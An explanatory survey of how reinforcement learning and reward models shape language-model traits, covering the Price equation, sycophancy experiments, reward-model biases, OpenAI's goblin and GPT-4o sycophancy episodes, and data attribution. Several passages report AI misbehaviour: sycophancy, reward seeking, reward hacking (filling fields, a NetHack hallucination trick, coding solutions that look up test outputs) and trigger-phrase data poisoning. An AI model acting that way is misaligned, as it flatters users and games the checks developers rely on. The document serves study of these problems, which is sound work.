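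Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model uses strategy A in 50% of its attempts and earns 0.6 on average when it does. It uses strategy B in 1% of attempts and earns 0.9. In all other attempts it earns 0.2, so its average reward is about 0.41. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the expected push on a strategy is its probability times its advantage:

- A: 0.50 × (0.6 − 0.41) ≈ 0.10
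- B: 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.41) ≈ 0.005

Training reinforces A about twenty times as strongly as B, although B is the better strategy. As the model uses A more often, B may become so rare that the model never tries it again. The developers' rules would still assign B a high reward, but that reward would no longer affect the model.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how such "rich-get-richer" dynamics depend on the model that enters reinforcement learning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the argument to motives and suggests that developers could use this to produce models that keep good values even when some training tasks reward harmful or greedy behavior.

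### The Price equation for a model in training

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank's comparison of evolution and learning is based on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model.

In this analysis, every possible answer to every prompt is a member of a population. An answer has probability P before an update and P′ afterwards. Its trait score s measures how much of the trait it has, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score, Σ P × s. The update multiplies each answer's probability by ω = P′/P, which corresponds to reproductive success in biology.

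Since P′ = ωP, the change in the trait level is

ΔT = Σ Pωs′ − Σ Ps

where s′ is the score after the update. If we write s′ as s + Δs, this becomes

ΔT = (Σ Pωs − Σ Ps) + Σ PωΔs

The average of ω is 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1. The part in parentheses is therefore the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if the answers that gained probability tended to have more of the trait:

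ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

E stands for the average. Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. If 40% of a model's answers are flattering and an update makes each of them 20% more probable, the covariance is 0.08 and the share of flattering answers rises to 48%.

In biology, the transmission term covers how offspring differ from their parents. For an AI's answers this term is zero, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term matters for traits inside the network, since the same answer may come with different internal activity after an update.

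The equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues instead had to test whether they could estimate the selection term accurately from a limited sample of answers.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

The first experiment used an artificial model simple enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also had an arbitrary trait that didn't affect the reward but was more common among good actions in some runs and among bad actions in others. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. With 64 or more sampled answers per update, the estimated change in the trait ended up within about 0.005 of the true change.

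Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward doesn't target, because the answers that have it gain or lose probability. In the artificial model there was selection *of* the trait but not selection *for* it. They compare this with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Their other comparison, with the long tail of the male widowbird, is less apt because in an experiment they cite, males mated more after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails, which looks like selection *for* long tails.

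Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question asked for (36 + 22) × 6 and gave four options, along with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The model received a reward for the correct answer, whatever the hint was. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no hints. They ran each condition with three random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question.

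They tested whether the model had become sycophantic, meaning it went along with the user's suggestion even when the suggestion was wrong. They asked it 512 other questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it. A model that ignored the hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

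By the end of training, one of the three models trained with 50% accurate hints followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints less than 50% accurate or with no hints. The models trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when shown no hint, so they could do the arithmetic. In every condition, the Price estimate of the total change in sycophancy, averaged over the seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change.

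With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if the hints are more accurate than that. That advantage might lead a model that hasn't yet learned the arithmetic to start copying. GRPO probably explains why some runs never stopped. Once a model copies the hint in all eight attempts at a question, all eight earn the same reward, whether the hint was right or wrong. The questions with wrong hints, which should have trained the model to do the arithmetic, then have no effect on it.

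Copying hints helped the model earn rewards, so it differs somewhat from floppy ears. It was arguably selected for, even though the reward rule never mentioned hints. The Price equation alone can't distinguish a trait that earns the reward from one that merely accompanies something that does, because the covariance can be equally large in both cases.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features, or patterns of internal activity, in a model with 2 billion weights as it learned to solve school math problems. They froze the part of the network that produced these features, which made the transmission term zero. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. These changes leveled off after three to five of the 20 updates, so the later updates contributed little to the effective training distribution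 of these features, although the model's math continued to improve.

### Does variety favor reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its purpose is to let developers address the cause of a harmful trait.

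One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the paper's toy model, mentioned earlier, each rollout either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't. Which kind spreads depends on how well each does at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how far practice at one task carries over to others. On a single task, reasoning about the reward can spread only if it starts out better or improves faster, but with many tasks it can also spread because its gains carry over better.

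Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rollouts, and each one gives the model practice both in a trick specific to its task and in working out what the grader rewards. On any other task, practice in the trick counts 1% as much, and practice in working out what the grader rewards counts 30% as much. If all 1,000 rollouts are on one task, the model gets 1,000 rollouts' worth of practice in each skill. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, the model gets about 20 rollouts' worth of practice in the trick for any one task (10 + 990 × 0.01), but 307 in working out what the grader rewards (10 + 990 × 0.3). How much a rollout on one task adds to reward-seeking on another therefore depends on how well its lesson transfers.

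The toy model makes some assumptions that its author calls unrealistic. One is that when a model gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at that task when it does think about reward. A commenter objects that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. The objection is important because trying to do what the user wants is a general strategy too, so variety in the training tasks alone gives no reason to expect a model to seek reward instead. There must also be tasks on which reward-seeking does better, such as those with faulty tests.

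The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, o3 became more sensitive to what it was taught the grader rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same approach to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo's training tasks may have been less varied, which would fit the hypothesis, but the two models probably also differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they had.

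### Calculating the composite

Laland and Brown doubted that anyone could compute the composite of ancestral conditions behind a human trait. For a fully logged AI model, we could calculate the equivalent by adding up every training update's effect on the trait and dividing each effect among the examples in that update's batch. The logs contain all the information needed, but the calculation would take a lot of compute, and tracing a behavior back to particular documents is even harder.

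However, somebody first has to name the trait and decide how to score it. In the runs where 90% of the hints were correct, a model that copied them would have looked good at arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues could tell copying from arithmetic skill because they had thought of sycophancy and written questions with wrong hints to measure it. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for a known trait, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

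The calculation also applies only to a run that has taken place, because we need the checkpoints from before and after the update to find ω. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe their method as accounting rather than forecasting.

Another run could have a very different effective training distribution. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained copies of one small model with 60 seeds, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the program used one of two wordings to ask the model what reward it should get, then used that number as the reward. The finished models all differed. Some claimed to have feelings, one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Runs with an outside grader would probably stay closer together, since the standards these models applied to their own answers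 could change during training. But even with a fixed grader, a prompt that changes one model may have no effect on another, because all of the second model's attempts at it earn the same reward.

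## What recorded rewards do not reveal

We can calculate how strongly a rollout changed a model without knowing what its reward measured, but we need to know what it measured to infer a motive. This question hardly arises for natural selection, because a variant's success is the number of offspring its bearers leave. Developers use a reward to stand for something else, such as helpfulness, and it may be a poor substitute.

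### How a reward model learns from choices

Because nobody can write a program that recognizes a good conversation, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers to the same question a rater will choose. They typically start from a language model and, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains, replace its output layer with one that produces a single numerical score.

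The usual method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. When a rater chooses A, gradient descent raises A's score relative to B's, and the change is larger if the model had given B the higher probability. After training on many such choices, the reward model can score answers that no person has rated.

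The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would leave every probability unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, but other ambiguities can matter more.

### Many rewards fit the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much about a reward function remains undetermined even with unlimited data. In the paper, a reward function is "partially identifiable" when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but can't single one out.

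Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Raters who compare whole answers don't reveal which part of an answer earned its score. A good two-paragraph answer might deserve one point for each paragraph, or both points for the second. Moving rewards between earlier and later steps in this way never changes which behavior is best.

Other ambiguities can change what a model should do. Suppose raters always prefer an accurate answer to a vague one, and a vague one to a wrong one. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Now suppose a model unsure of the facts can either answer vaguely or make a confident guess that is equally likely to be accurate or wrong. Under the first set of scores, both options are worth 2 on average, but under the second, the guess is worth 50.5 and the vague answer is still worth 2. Raters' mistakes can help show which scores are closer to the truth. If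 raters err more often when two answers are close in value, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, their error rates are evidence of how large the gaps are.

Raters also can't compare things that never happen. If a model can't send money during training, no choice in the data constrains the reward for sending it. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a system in use can reach situations very different from those in training, the learned reward for those situations depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. They assume a simple, fully observable world and raters whose errors follow the formula exactly, so real datasets probably constrain the reward less than their results suggest.

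A fully logged model's record includes the reward model. We therefore know which reward function the developers used and can compute its score for any answer. Evolutionary psychologists have nothing comparable. But the reward model consists of billions of weights, and having them doesn't give us a description in words of what raises the score.

### Raters who judge by different standards

The raters' own reasons are harder to recover. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. It may be the rater's identity, a passing mood or the instructions for that batch. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, mixes comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one.

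Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by their Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 20 raters compare three answers. A is accurate but cold, B is warm but long-winded, and C is short.

| Number of raters | What they judge by | Their ranking |
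|---|---|---|
| 8 | Accuracy | A, B, C |
| 7 | Warmth | B, C, A |
| 5 | Brevity | C, A, B |

Thirteen of the 20 raters prefer A to B, and eight prefer A to C, so A wins 52.5% of its comparisons. B wins 55%, because seven raters prefer it to A and fifteen prefer it to C. C wins 42.5%. The reward model will therefore rank the answers B, A, C, even though 65% of the raters prefer A to B and none of them holds that order. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first, so an answer's score can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

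The choices also do not record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose that including this information makes answers one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the rest. Average usefulness rises by 1.2 points, but four out of five users will choose the answer without the information.

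As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range may mean that raters used conflicting standards. On HH-RLHF, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which comparisons used which standard. A developer could run the method on old data, but would have to do more work to identify the standards.

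### Love and freedom

Even if we knew every rater's standards, the reward model might have values that came from somewhere else. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) compared how ten openly available reward models scored every possible one-token answer to questions about values, and found large differences between models with similar training objectives.

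*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of differences between reward models. It describes two that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's language model Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

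To see if this pattern was general, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skill, or with "communion", such as love and friendship. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words. Gemma and Llama already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words after pretraining, before any preference training.

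Developers might have treated the two families differently, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, one from a small Gemma model and one from a small Llama model. They used the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 choices for both. The gap in values was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

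Training on more data reduced the differences between reward models. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 choices to overcome the difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another team's Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 choices, although that team's method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

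One-word answers are an unusual test, and a preference for freedom over love may have little effect on how a reward model scores an ordinary answer about taxes or travel. However, Christian and colleagues note that searches for high-scoring longer answers found the same patterns. Either way, the controlled experiment shows that identical records of human choices can produce reward models with different values. Probably few of the choices concerned love or freedom, so they left the starting model's leanings mostly in place. To explain a reward, we may therefore have to examine the pretraining of the model that assigned it.

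### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming, since a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

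A few months later, GPT-5.4 produced many more mentions of goblins. This time the investigators found that they clustered among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The model was instructed to use playful language for this personality, which explained some of the quirkiness, but it was not instructed to mention goblins.

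The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That did not explain the goblins in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy, since developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But when the investigators tracked both conditions over training, they found that the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit by imitation. The fine-tuning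 data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the result, which looks more like a goblin. As a stopgap, developers told the model in Codex to "never talk about goblins" or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt and was public before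 OpenAI explained it.

The outputs and rewards that revealed the cause of the goblin references came from OpenAI's own training runs. Finding the cause still took months because nobody knew which word to look for or which reward to suspect. The log would have shown scores for nerdiness but none for mentioning goblins.

The audit also does not establish what the reward measured. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the word could have spread because it appeared in a style that the reward favored. Someone could test this by adding a goblin to an answer, changing nothing else, and checking whether the score rises.

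In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins under one set of instructions, then tested whether the habit spread to others. They repeated this with 15 sets of instructions, two starting models and three other habits, including sycophancy, producing 120 trained models. A habit tended to spread further when the model's internal activity under the training instructions was more similar to its activity with no special instructions. The correlation between this similarity and how far the habit spread was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

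Earlier training also mattered. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction much as it would with no instruction. When they later taught it sycophancy under special instructions, the habit was only 5.6 percentage points more common under those instructions than elsewhere, compared with 26 points without the first step. These models learned mainly by imitation and are much smaller than GPT-5.4, so the explanation may not apply to it. If it does, we can't tell from a reward and its context alone whether the behavior it encourages will stay in that context.

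### When users' ratings joined the reward

Another OpenAI episode involved a reward with a well-understood source. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

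OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. We can illustrate how this might happen with invented scores for an honest answer and a flattering one.

| | Main reward | User ratings | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
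| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets a higher combined reward than the honest one only when the weight on user ratings exceeds about 29%. The individual rewards are the same at any weighting, and each may reasonably measure what it is supposed to.

OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it, and OpenAI released the update. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer just after reading it, so the log does not show whether the advice turned out well.

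### Rules that anyone can read

Developers can avoid some of these problems by computing rewards with a program. We can read the program and know exactly what it rewards, but it is much harder to think of every way to satisfy it.

*AVCORP* (2026) describes training a model to spot deception in a game where some players are secretly Evil. One of the original rewards was the share of players for whom the model had written two hypotheses and chosen either Good or Evil. The model could earn the maximum by filling in every field, whichever players it accused. Four of the five original rewards reached their maximum during training, and the model could max out two of those four without identifying any Evil players. The developers replaced these two with rewards that compare the model's judgments with the players' true roles.

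Unlike that flaw, the one Klissarov and colleagues met in 2024 was not obvious from reading the rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how they trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in the computer game NetHack. The program checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent learned to take a drug that made its character hallucinate, so that the symbol appeared beside it, and the program counted this as success. Earlier, less capable algorithms had attempted the same task without discovering the trick, so the flaw had stayed hidden even though the rule was there to read.

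Coding tasks have the same weakness. A program can pass the visible tests by looking up their expected outputs. Zhao and colleagues count this as cheating if the program fails tests that the model couldn't see. In their reinforcement learning experiments, ordinary training produced cheating in 42% to 55% of solutions. When they added a penalty that kept the model close to its original default behavior, the rate fell to at most 0.2% under every set of instructions they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

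A full log offers some protection here, because developers who suspect a cheat can go back and run every old program on new tests.

### What researchers can recover

Some of what a reward model responds to is now fairly easy to detect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that the models still had known biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases related to answer order and to the writing styles of particular AI models. They could reduce some of these biases with a simple adjustment to the reward model's internal activity, but not others.

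Fein and colleagues started with a list of features to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a limited number of features, to find how paired answers typically differ. Another model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

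Across seven datasets, an average of four features per pair achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. One dataset included reasons that raters had written down. At least one active feature matched the rater's reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

The datasets often disagreed. Jokes helped an answer win on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the cases that Movva and colleagues examined, the winning answer was often unsafe. Reversing the votes on 1,000 such pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% without harming its other abilities. A developer who pooled these datasets would have trained on contradictory standards, much like those of the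 20 raters above.

A clearly named feature can still be misleading. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. This was probably because the answers were off topic, not because the raters didn't care about the environment. Of the raters, 75% described themselves as politically center or left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could nonetheless learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

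Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by experimenting on it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain in words why one answer scored higher than another, then tested each explanation by editing the answers. If the explanation was that the higher-scoring answer gave a concrete example, for instance, they would add an example to the lower-scoring answer and expect its score to rise, and remove the example from the higher-scoring answer and expect its score to fall. Nobody can test how an ancestral predator would have responded to slower humans, but researchers can use a saved reward model to score as many altered answers as they like.

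The explanations passed both tests only 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer, which was better than GPT-4o's 35% to 38% without special training. Some failures may have come from the rewriting, since it is hard to remove an example without changing anything else. But the same explainers scored much higher, at 82% to 92%, on how well their explanations predicted which answer the reward model would prefer. An explanation can therefore fit past scores well without identifying what produced them.

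## Finding causes in trillions of words of data

Most of a training record is text. Olmo 3's pretraining text contained 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 100,000 years to read it all. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens, which would take about 180,000 years at the same pace.

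Reading only a sample of the data can miss the cause of a behavior, because a few documents can have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

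How often something occurs in the data is therefore a poor guide to its effect. If 250 such documents were scattered through Olmo 3's corpus, a person who spent a century reading a random thousandth of it would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

AI models can now do much of the reading. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, one pass through Olmo 3's pretraining text would cost about $600,000. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the larger model cost about $2.75 million, so a developer could afford such a pass. Telling the model what to look for is harder. In the goblin case, searching for the right word was enough to find the relevant outputs, but some causes don't resemble their effects at all.

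### Leaving data out and training again

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behavior. The standard method is to retrain the model without an example and see whether the behavior changes. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes this as exact but far too expensive for large models. At Olmo 3's price, testing a thousand documents one at a time would cost $2.75 billion.

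Random variation between training runs also makes causes hard to find. If two runs on the same data can differ by a percentage point, the effect of a single document will usually be too small to detect. Researchers therefore tend to remove examples in groups and repeat each run with several random seeds.

Even a perfect experiment can mislead us if two documents teach a model the same thing. Suppose either of two web pages would be enough to teach a model some false fact. If we remove only one, the model still learns the fact from the other, so after testing each page this way we might conclude that neither mattered. One remedy is to average a document's effect over many different subsets of the data, but that takes far more retraining.

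### Influence functions and cheaper methods

Influence functions estimate the result of the experiment without running it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula, which we can write as

I(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here φ is the level of the behavior and ∇φ is the direction that raises it fastest, like T and ∇T earlier. L(z) is the model's loss on example z, a measure of how badly it predicts z, so −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction. The same push moves the weights a long way in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because training on the other examples soon counteracts it.

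Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and an example pushes on both with a strength of 1. Counting the example slightly more heavily would move the first weight by 0.1 units and the second by 10, so the example would have a hundred times more influence on a behavior that depends on the second weight than on one that depends equally strongly on the first.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop large models before then.

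Gradient similarity takes less computation because it leaves out H and measures only how closely the example's push lines up with the direction that raises the behavior. In the two-weight example, it would be the same for both behaviors, so it would miss the hundredfold difference. Using a probe takes even less computation. A probe is a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies a behavior, and the researcher scores each training example by how much activity it produces in that direction.

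Kowal and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the work of approximating H, and the simplest probe took 57 seconds. At those speeds, one machine would need about 360 years to score Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents with influence functions, and about 18 years with the probe. A large company could split the scoring across thousands of machines, but it would have to repeat most of the work for each new behavior.

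### A planted habit

To test an attribution method, researchers need a behavior whose cause they already know. Nautiyal (2026) released such a test, BehaviorTrace, in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* Nautiyal tried to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to say "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained the word "frobnitz". The model first learned from ten worked examples, then went through 1,000 updates of GRPO. During the first 200 updates, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause. By the end of training, the model said QZXBT on 100%, 40% or 70% of the test prompts, depending on the seed.

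Nautiyal used leave-out retraining to confirm that rollouts of this kind matter, in a closely matched earlier setup where the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect.

Nautiyal then tested whether gradient methods could find the boosted rollouts without retraining. Each method picked as many rollouts as there were true causes, and random picks would have been right about 9% of the time. The methods that looked for gradients favoring QZXBT were right 38% to 42% of the time. A control that ranked rollouts only by gradient size, with no information about QZXBT, was right 42%, 40% and 39% of the time on the three seeds, matching or beating the best targeted method on two of them.

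The control did well because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards. The bonus made rewards unequal, so updates with boosted rollouts tended to have large gradients. In this test, all the rollouts in an update also shared one gradient, so no method could tell them apart. Among the early updates that changed the model, every method performed about as well as chance, which means the methods had found when the model was learning but not which rollouts caused the learning.

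For a finer test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The log contained only short codes derived from the rollouts, not their text, so this test used new rollouts from saved checkpoints. (With a fully logged model, Nautiyal could have used the originals.) By this stage, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, and a response without it was unusual for the model. A simple measure of how probable the model found each response therefore identified QZXBT at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed:

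| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

These scores are the probability of ranking a rollout with QZXBT above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A researcher who ran only seed 0 would have concluded that size is informative and direction is useless, and one who ran only seed 1 would have concluded the opposite. A fresh batch of responses from the same seed 1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly different from chance.

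One signal did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal computed the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone and compared it with a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead placed QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarity was near zero or negative. The gradient of a whole response probably hides the signal because QZXBT is only a small part of the response.

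This is a small model, and Nautiyal tested only one of the targeted methods on individual rollouts. But QZXBT should be among the easiest behaviors to trace, since a text search would find every rollout that contains it, which isn't possible for sycophancy.

### Where attribution has worked

Attribution has done better on fixed datasets. Researchers can check a method's ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and measuring the behavior again.

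In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to a range of test questions were harmful, including answers unrelated to careers. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They retrained the model 12 times for each filter, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

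Every example in the dataset was bad advice, so a reader looking for bad advice would have flagged them all. The influence scores predicted the effects better than a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence score.

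Influence scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models agreed much less, and some of the correlations were negative for career and educational advice. An example that is important for one model may therefore be unimportant for another, as we would expect if each model has its own effective training distribution.

Kowal and colleagues address a different weakness of influence functions, which often pick out examples that merely share words with the model's answer. In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, here "evil". It traced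 the answer to text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. In retraining experiments on four datasets, it was also better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made a model more evil.

Probes that need little compute can also work well. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), investigates a fault that Ai2 accidentally introduced into an earlier model, OLMo 2. Preference tuning had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from the difference between the model's answers before and after preference tuning, and used it to rank all 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

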